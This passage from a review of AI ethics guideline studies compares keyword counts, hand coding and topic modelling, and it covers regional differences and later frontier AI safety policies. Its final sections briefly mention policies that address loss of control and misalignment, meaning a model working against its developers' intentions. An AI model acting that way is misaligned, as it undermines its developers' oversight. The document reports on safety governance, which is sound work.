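Zeng and colleagues had reported that companies mention collaboration more, and privacy and security less, and that governments mention security more and accountability less. Schiff and colleagues' categories match some of these topics. Rudschies and colleagues offer a second check with 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019, 14 of them from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from companies. They went through every document twice and recorded which principles it mentioned. Converted from percentages to numbers of documents, their results for the relevant topics are:

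| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Experts (14) | Companies (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Safety and security | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 |

These numbers measure something slightly different from the 2018 comparison, which counted how often words occurred. A company that mentions privacy once counts fully here but would have added very little to the 2018 counts.

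Schiff and colleagues' data do not support the claim about privacy. Privacy was among their five most prominent topics, and they report that all three types of issuer treated these five as important. The table also shows hardly any gap. Their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists privacy among the issues that companies pay more attention to, because it seems to have technical fixes. That last point is somewhat uncertain, since the summary says the same of explainability, while the article reports that NGOs stress explainability more than companies do. Still, Zeng and colleagues suggested that companies avoid privacy because it is a sensitive issue, when companies probably were not avoiding it.

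Security is harder to check because the later categories differ from the 2018 topic, whose keywords are about cyberattacks and confidentiality. Schiff and colleagues instead have "safety and reliability", which was also among the top five, and "misuse and hostile use", which NGOs stressed more than companies. In the table, which combines safety with security, companies are somewhat behind. That fits the 2018 paper, but public bodies are level with the experts rather than ahead of them.

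The 2018 paper singled out governments for neglecting accountability, but the later studies point to companies. Schiff and colleagues did not single out governments, and found that NGOs emphasised accountability more than companies did. In the table, public bodies are one document behind the experts, which is no real difference. The gap between companies (7 of 12) and experts (12 of 14) is larger, but could still be chance in a sample this small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.19. The evidence that companies emphasise accountability less therefore comes mainly from the larger study.

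Nobody really tested the claim about collaboration. Collaboration is not among Hagendorff's 22 issues, and neither Schiff and colleagues nor Rudschies and colleagues report on it as a topic. The closest evidence is a general remark by Rudschies and colleagues that companies mentioned no principle more often than both other groups. That would count against the 2018 result if collaboration was among the 49 principles they recorded, but they do not name it.

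Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles complained that many AI companies had not taken safety seriously. The later work found that, at least in the documents, safety and reliability was a priority for companies as well as for governments and NGOs.

Reading the documents also revealed differences that the ten topics of 2018 could not show. In Schiff and colleagues' data, governments stood out most clearly for their concern with economic growth and unemployment, and none of the 57 hand-picked keywords is about either. In Rudschies and colleagues' sample, 10 of the 14 public documents and 9 of the 14 expert documents mention freedom as a principle, but none of the 12 company documents does. In 2018, "freedom" was only one of the keywords for the humanity topic, so a company that wrote only that AI should be "beneficial" covered that topic just as well.

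### AGI and what each method misses

Zeng and colleagues found that most of their documents did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Hagendorff went further in his preprint, writing that none of his 21 guidelines discusses the danger of "a malevolent AGI or existential threats". Two documents in his sample, the Asilomar AI Principles and the OpenAI Charter, contradict this claim. Both were also in the 2018 sample.

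The Asilomar list has a principle on catastrophic and existential risks, which calls for planning and precautions in proportion to their expected impact. The OpenAI Charter opens with AGI, describing the company's mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also warns that the last stage of development could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. A third document in Hagendorff's sample, the Beijing AI Principles, calls for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The Asilomar principles contradict his sentence because they name existential risks outright. His sentence could still hold for the Charter if "malevolent" is read very strictly, since a reckless race is not malevolence.

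His rule against isolated mentions does not explain the mistake either, because he made an exception for short documents, and the Asilomar principles (646 words in his table) and the Charter (441) both seem short enough to qualify. A more likely reason is that AGI is not among his 22 issues, so he never had to check each guideline for it. The sentence probably reflects a general impression. In the journal version, Hagendorff (2020) dropped the sentence and called the omission of AGI justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative", but he still wrote that the guidelines do not discuss AGI, even though the Charter is in the same table.

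The keyword count did not make this error, because both documents contain one of its keywords. It misses ideas expressed in unexpected words, such as the Asilomar principle on existential risks. A reader can also miss ideas if the table has no row for them.

Schiff and colleagues did include "AGI and existential threats" among their 25 topics, and it was one of the six least covered. This supports the 2018 finding that most documents leave the subject out, but not Hagendorff's stronger claim. Most of the documents that raised the subject called these concerns uncertain or unrealistic and did not support making them a priority, which a word count could not have shown. Under the 2018 rule, a document that mentions superintelligence only to dismiss it still covers the topic, so the number of documents that treated AGI as a serious concern may have been even smaller than the 2018 count suggests.

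In practice, coding by hand and matching keywords are more similar than they sound. To keep their scores consistent, Schiff and colleagues assigned a passage to a topic only if the passage used the relevant keywords or was otherwise unambiguous. For example, a statement that AI may harm some groups more than others counted toward inequality, but not toward vulnerable populations unless it named such a group. They still sometimes found it hard to tell bias from inequality, and they merged, renamed and removed several topics after scoring had begun.

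Results for the same topic also vary between studies. Privacy appears in 56% of the documents according to Jobin and colleagues, 81% according to Hagendorff's preprint and 87.5% according to Rudschies and colleagues. Differences in strictness cannot fully explain this variation, because Hagendorff usually required a full paragraph and still got a much higher figure than Jobin and colleagues. The choice of documents probably matters more. Hagendorff selected guidelines that try to cover AI ethics as a whole, while the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' 2019 survey include texts on single subjects, such as gender inclusion or automated driving, where privacy is less relevant.

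Anyone who runs a keyword count on the same texts with the same word lists will get the same numbers. Hand coding depends on judgements that another team might make differently, and the best remedy is to publish them. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues published theirs for each document in the *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, a public dataset, so readers can check a score against the document itself.

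## Larger collections and comparisons by region, 2020 to 2026

The LAIP collection had at least 76 documents in October 2020 and kept growing. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) found 90 there when they gathered material for *Worldwide AI Ethics*, a review of 200 guidelines. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) puts the number at over 100. The project's web page, *Projects*, gives the purpose of linking the documents as "Optimizing Symbiosis", which Zeng connects with harmony.

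### Broad and finer topics

In 2018, one document covered all ten broad topics, but two years later none covered more than 70% of the "finer topics" in Zeng's slides. Adding documents cannot lower the highest coverage if none are removed and the topics and matching rules stay the same. So the topics or the rules must have changed, and dividing the topics more finely is enough to cause such a drop.

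Suppose each of the ten topics has three parts, which makes 30 finer topics. Document A mentions one part of every topic. Document B omits four topics but mentions all three parts of the other six.

| | Broad topics | Finer topics |
|---|---|---|
| Document A | 10/10 = 100% | 10/30 ≈ 33% |
| Document B | 6/10 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% |

A is far ahead on the broad topics and far behind on the finer ones. More generally, if every broad topic has k parts and a document covers a share c of the broad topics, then

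c/k ≤ coverage of finer topics ≤ c

The upper limit holds because a document that mentions any part of a topic also covers that topic, and the lower limit holds because each covered topic contributes at least one part.

For example, the 2018 keywords "explainable", "audit" and "predictable" all counted toward transparency. A document containing only "explainable" therefore covered transparency completely, but it would cover just one topic out of three if each word were a separate topic.

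### Where the 2018 documents came from

Zeng and colleagues did not compare regions, and their sample could not have supported such a comparison. Twelve of the 27 documents come from issuers based in the United States, four from Japan, three from Britain, and one each from Canada, China, Germany and the European Union. The other four come from international groups, such as IEEE and UNI Global Union. None come from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Oceania.

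The only Chinese document is HAIP, from the authors' own institute. A single document cannot show how much Chinese documents differ from each other, which a t-test needs to know. The variance of a group is

s² = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / (n − 1)

and with n = 1 this is 0/0, which has no value.

Region and issuer type are hard to separate. Two of Japan's four documents come from one government ministry, while half of the American documents come from companies and none from the government. If the Japanese documents had mentioned security more often, that could have been because ministries write differently from companies.

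### Two larger studies

Corrêa and colleagues started with two sources, LAIP and an inventory of 167 documents kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. They removed duplicates and searched the web for more, ending up with 200 documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers divided up the documents and recorded the principles in each, beginning with a list from earlier reviews. The team later added principles that came up more than ten times and didn't fit anywhere else. One person then went through all the documents to apply the same standard to each. This produced 17 groups of principles.

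The most common principles barely differ between continents. Transparency, reliability and safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability are the top five in both North America and Europe. In Asia, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) is fifth, at 74% of documents, and accountability is sixth, at 70%. But East Asia, which makes up most of the Asian group, has only 23 documents in the review, so a gap of four percentage points is about one document.

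The lower rankings vary more. In the United States, freedom and autonomy come sixth (38%), while in the United Kingdom sixth place is a group that combines open source, fair competition and cooperation (46%, or 11 of 24 documents).

Some regional differences may reflect who issued the documents rather than where they came from. Companies wrote 24 of the 69 North American documents and governments wrote 12, while academic institutions wrote 5 of the 11 Chinese documents. Across the whole sample, governments most often named transparency (89.5%), companies named reliability and safety (87.5%), and NGOs named fairness (88.2%). The company figure is another reason to doubt the 2018 complaint that companies neglected safety, at least in their documents.

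Corrêa and colleagues could read English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, so they could include a Chinese or Japanese document only if a translation existed. They found one document from India and warn against concluding that countries with few documents pay no attention to AI ethics. Most of the documents are also older than the review's date suggests, as 129 of the 200 appeared between 2017 and 2019.

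In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), Tidjon and Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal returned to counting keywords. They inspected more than 350 reports and websites and kept 100 from 2016 to 2022. They searched the principles for word fragments, such as "Transparen", which matches both "transparent" and "transparency", and sorted the matches under 33 keywords.

| Home of the issuer | Zeng and colleagues (27 documents) | Corrêa and colleagues (200 documents) | Tidjon and Khomh (521 keyword matches) |
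|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 (44%) | 58 (29%) | 167 (32%) |
| United Kingdom | 3 (11%) | 24 (12%) | 53 (10%) |
| Germany | 1 (4%) | 20 (10%) | 28 (5%) |
| Canada | 1 (4%) | 11 (6%) | 29 (6%) |
| China | 1 (4%) | 11 (6%) | 27 (5%) |
| Japan | 4 (15%) | 8 (4%) | 25 (5%) |
| India | 0 | 1 (0.5%) | 5 (1%) |

Transparency was the most widespread principle in both Europe and Asia. Fairness came second in Europe and accountability second in Asia, where it appeared in seven of eight countries and territories. In the review of 200 guidelines, accountability was only sixth in Asia, so the two studies differ on what is typical of the continent. The review ranks principles by the number of documents, while the other study ranks them by the number of countries.

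China is the only Asian country for which Tidjon and Khomh found no match for accountability, but the Beijing AI Principles ask developers to make AI "more traceable, auditable and accountable". This phrase is in the explanation of a principle called "Be Ethical". Tidjon and Khomh seem to have worked largely from short titles, which would miss it.

The only evidence on Africa is a document by Research ICT Africa, an institute in South Africa. It has six principles, and the study reports six keywords for the country, including safety, fairness and privacy. The safety match probably came from the word "safeguards", because the search pattern was any word containing "Safe". Two of the principles are more distinctive, one on defining African values for AI and the other on taking an open-minded and humble approach. None of the 33 keywords covers either principle, so the counting made the document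 look more like the rest of the sample than it is.

The list of 29 countries also contains both "Amsterdam" and "Netherlands". The matches by continent add up to 557 instead of 521, and the extra 36 are all in Europe (31) and North America (5). International organisations with offices there might account for the surplus, but Tidjon and Khomh do not explain it. Transparency is so common that these errors hardly affect its rank, but they could easily change the order of principles with only a few matches.

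### A claim of agreement between cultures

Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses the LAIP collection to support his theory that ethical values emerge when cultures meet and respond to each other, a process he calls "cultural co-genesis". He rejects both the idea that one culture's values should apply everywhere and the idea that each culture has values others cannot share. As evidence, he names ten themes on which he thinks documents from different cultures converge: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability, well-being, sustainability, collaboration, long-term responsibility and dignity.

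He describes his method as "our own interpretive reading of the project's keyword taxonomy", the list of topics and keywords that LAIP uses to search the documents, and he did not count anything. But the list records what LAIP's builders looked for. Six of his ten themes share names with topics in the 2018 paper, and well-being and dignity were keywords under humanity. These terms would be on the list even if no Chinese document mentioned them.

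Testing for convergence would require sorting the documents by cultural background, measuring how often each group discusses each theme, and reading the passages to see whether their recommendations match. Younas suggests that fairness may mean equity in Western thought, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic law, but quotes no documents from the collection that use the word in these ways.

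He also notes that many of the documents refer to or echo each other, and he takes this as a sign of dialogue, but it could equally be a sign that some issuers copied others. The G20, a forum of large economies, took its AI principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Two documents that agree because one copied the other are not independent evidence of agreement. One would also expect copying if the most powerful countries set the terms and the others adopted them, which is the situation his theory is meant to replace.

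Younas also makes a weaker claim, that different cultures at least recognise the same questions as worth discussing. The similar top fives of Corrêa and colleagues support this for North America, Europe and East Asia, but there is little evidence for the African, Islamic and Indigenous traditions he writes about. As examples of LAIP's range, he names the European Union, Japan, China, Canada, Google, Baidu and Tencent.

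### Text mining without a fixed keyword list

Newer software can compare whole passages instead of single words. In *Evaluation of Document Similarity between Corporate AI Ethics Guideline and UNESCO's AI Ethics Recommendation*, Suzuki (2023) used a language model to score from 0 to 1 how close 49 company guidelines are in meaning to ten parts of the UNESCO text. The guidelines were close to the UNESCO text on privacy and gave less weight to sustainability. This method doesn't depend on exact words, but someone still chooses the ten subjects in advance.

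Topic modelling removes that step as well. In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) applied it to eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. These include the ethics guidelines of an expert group appointed by the European Commission and the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. The program they used, BERTopic, works roughly like this:

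1. The researchers split each document into sentences.
2. A language model turns each sentence into a vector.
3. The program groups sentences whose vectors are close together.
4. It lists the words most typical of each group.
5. People read these lists and give the groups names.

The 2018 study used the same vector for a word in every sentence. Here the vector depends on the whole sentence, so "arms race" and "gender, race, sexual orientation" would probably end up in different groups.

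To find typical words, BERTopic gives each word w in a group g the score

score(w, g) = n(w, g) × ln(1 + A / n(w))

where n(w, g) is how often the word occurs in that group, n(w) is how often it occurs in all groups together, and A is the average number of words in a group. Imagine ten groups of 100 words each. "Audit" occurs ten times in one group and nowhere else, so it scores 10 × ln(1 + 100/10) ≈ 24.0 there. "System" occurs ten times in every group and scores 10 × ln(1 + 100/100) ≈ 6.9. The two words are equally frequent in the first group, but only "audit" helps to identify its subject.

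The program found 227 groups in the eight documents. The researchers could not make enough sense of about 14% of them (some 32 groups) to interpret them. Two experts named the rest, first separately and then together, and arrived at 100 themes. Before the AI Act, the documents were mostly about ethical AI, data governance and risks, especially to vulnerable people. From the Act onwards, enforcement, documentation and risk assessment became prominent, and the environment and the future of work received less attention. None of the 57 keywords from 2018 is about enforcement or documentation, so counting those keywords would have missed much of the change.

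In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to five non-EU documents, from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. They named 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with only 26 in both sets. The non-EU documents put more emphasis on sustainable development and global cooperation. The study compares institutions more than cultures, because EU countries also belong to most of the other organisations.

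A legal researcher also coded six of the 13 documents by hand and found 75 concepts. The software had produced 100 + 58 − 26 = 132 topics, and the combined list has 157 entries. If the team removed only duplicates when merging the lists, 75 + 132 − 157 = 50 concepts were on both lists and 25 were only on the researcher's.

One of these results bears on the 2018 finding that governments mention accountability less. Golpayegani and colleagues report that accountability was central to the expert group's guidelines but less prevalent in the AI Act and later EU documents, which instead discuss compliance, enforcement and the duties of each company in the supply chain. By the 2018 method, the EU would seem to have lost interest in accountability while it was making companies legally answerable. Golpayegani and colleagues think the new rules still leave gaps in responsibility for data providers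 and model developers.

The hand coding also contradicts a result from the 2022 keyword study, in which Tidjon and Khomh concluded that the OECD principles omit privacy. The titles of the five principles do not mention it, but the legal researcher read the full recommendation and listed privacy among its main subjects.

Topic modelling can therefore reveal subjects that nobody thought to look for, and it can handle more text than a small team can read. People still have to choose the documents, adjust the program, discard the groups that make no sense, name the others, and judge whether two documents agree. Golpayegani and colleagues found that institutions use terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" for different values, and the program may well group sentences that use such terms in similar ways.

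### Safety and AGI in later documents

The Beijing AI Principles took up the 2018 paper's call for long-term planning for AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led their release, and Tsinghua University and Peking University endorsed them the same day, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. The clause on long-term planning calls for research into the risks and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. It does not specify who should do this, or what a developer should do if a system becomes dangerous.

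The review of 200 guidelines does not show clearly how many other documents discussed AGI. Corrêa and colleagues classified three of the 200 (1.5%) as mainly about long-term problems, a share they call low. But they placed another 52% in a mixed category for both short-term and long-term problems. That category includes existential risks along with job losses, election interference and environmental damage, so a document could be in it without mentioning AGI.

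Since 2023, leading AI companies have published a more specific kind of document, usually called a frontier safety policy. It describes which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger precautions apply. Nine have conditions for halting a model's release, and eight have conditions for halting its development. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development for one with "Critical" capability.

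METR also lists the dangers that each policy covers. Six of the twelve policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon, include AI that automates AI research or improves itself. Naver's and xAI's policies include loss of control, and Google DeepMind's also includes misalignment, which here means a model working against its developers' intentions. Eight of the twelve therefore cover at least one danger that people associate with AGI. A search for the 2018 keywords would have missed nearly all of this. In METR's list of policies and dangers, "AGI" occurs only in the title of Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy*, and "superintelligence" does not occur.

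These policies are a different type of document from the 2018 principles, and there is no sign that the LAIP paper influenced them. Of the eight companies in the paper's sample, only OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind (the last two now as Google DeepMind) are among the twelve.

The commitments are often weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. In many policies, companies say only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. On loss of control, they mostly describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they will use. The scores reflect what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

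They also calculated that a company would score 54%, triple the median, if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. This amounts to combining the policies, much as Zeng and colleagues wanted to combine lists of principles. No company had written down practices that would earn the remaining 46%.

Some commitments now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The companies still choose their own thresholds, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises them for setting these ad hoc and with little justification. It proposes a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it.

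In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the Asilomar principles nine years earlier, assessed nine companies and found that they did not meet safety standards (La Nación, *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe*, 2026). The same week, the American radio programme Here & Now reported on an outside review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).
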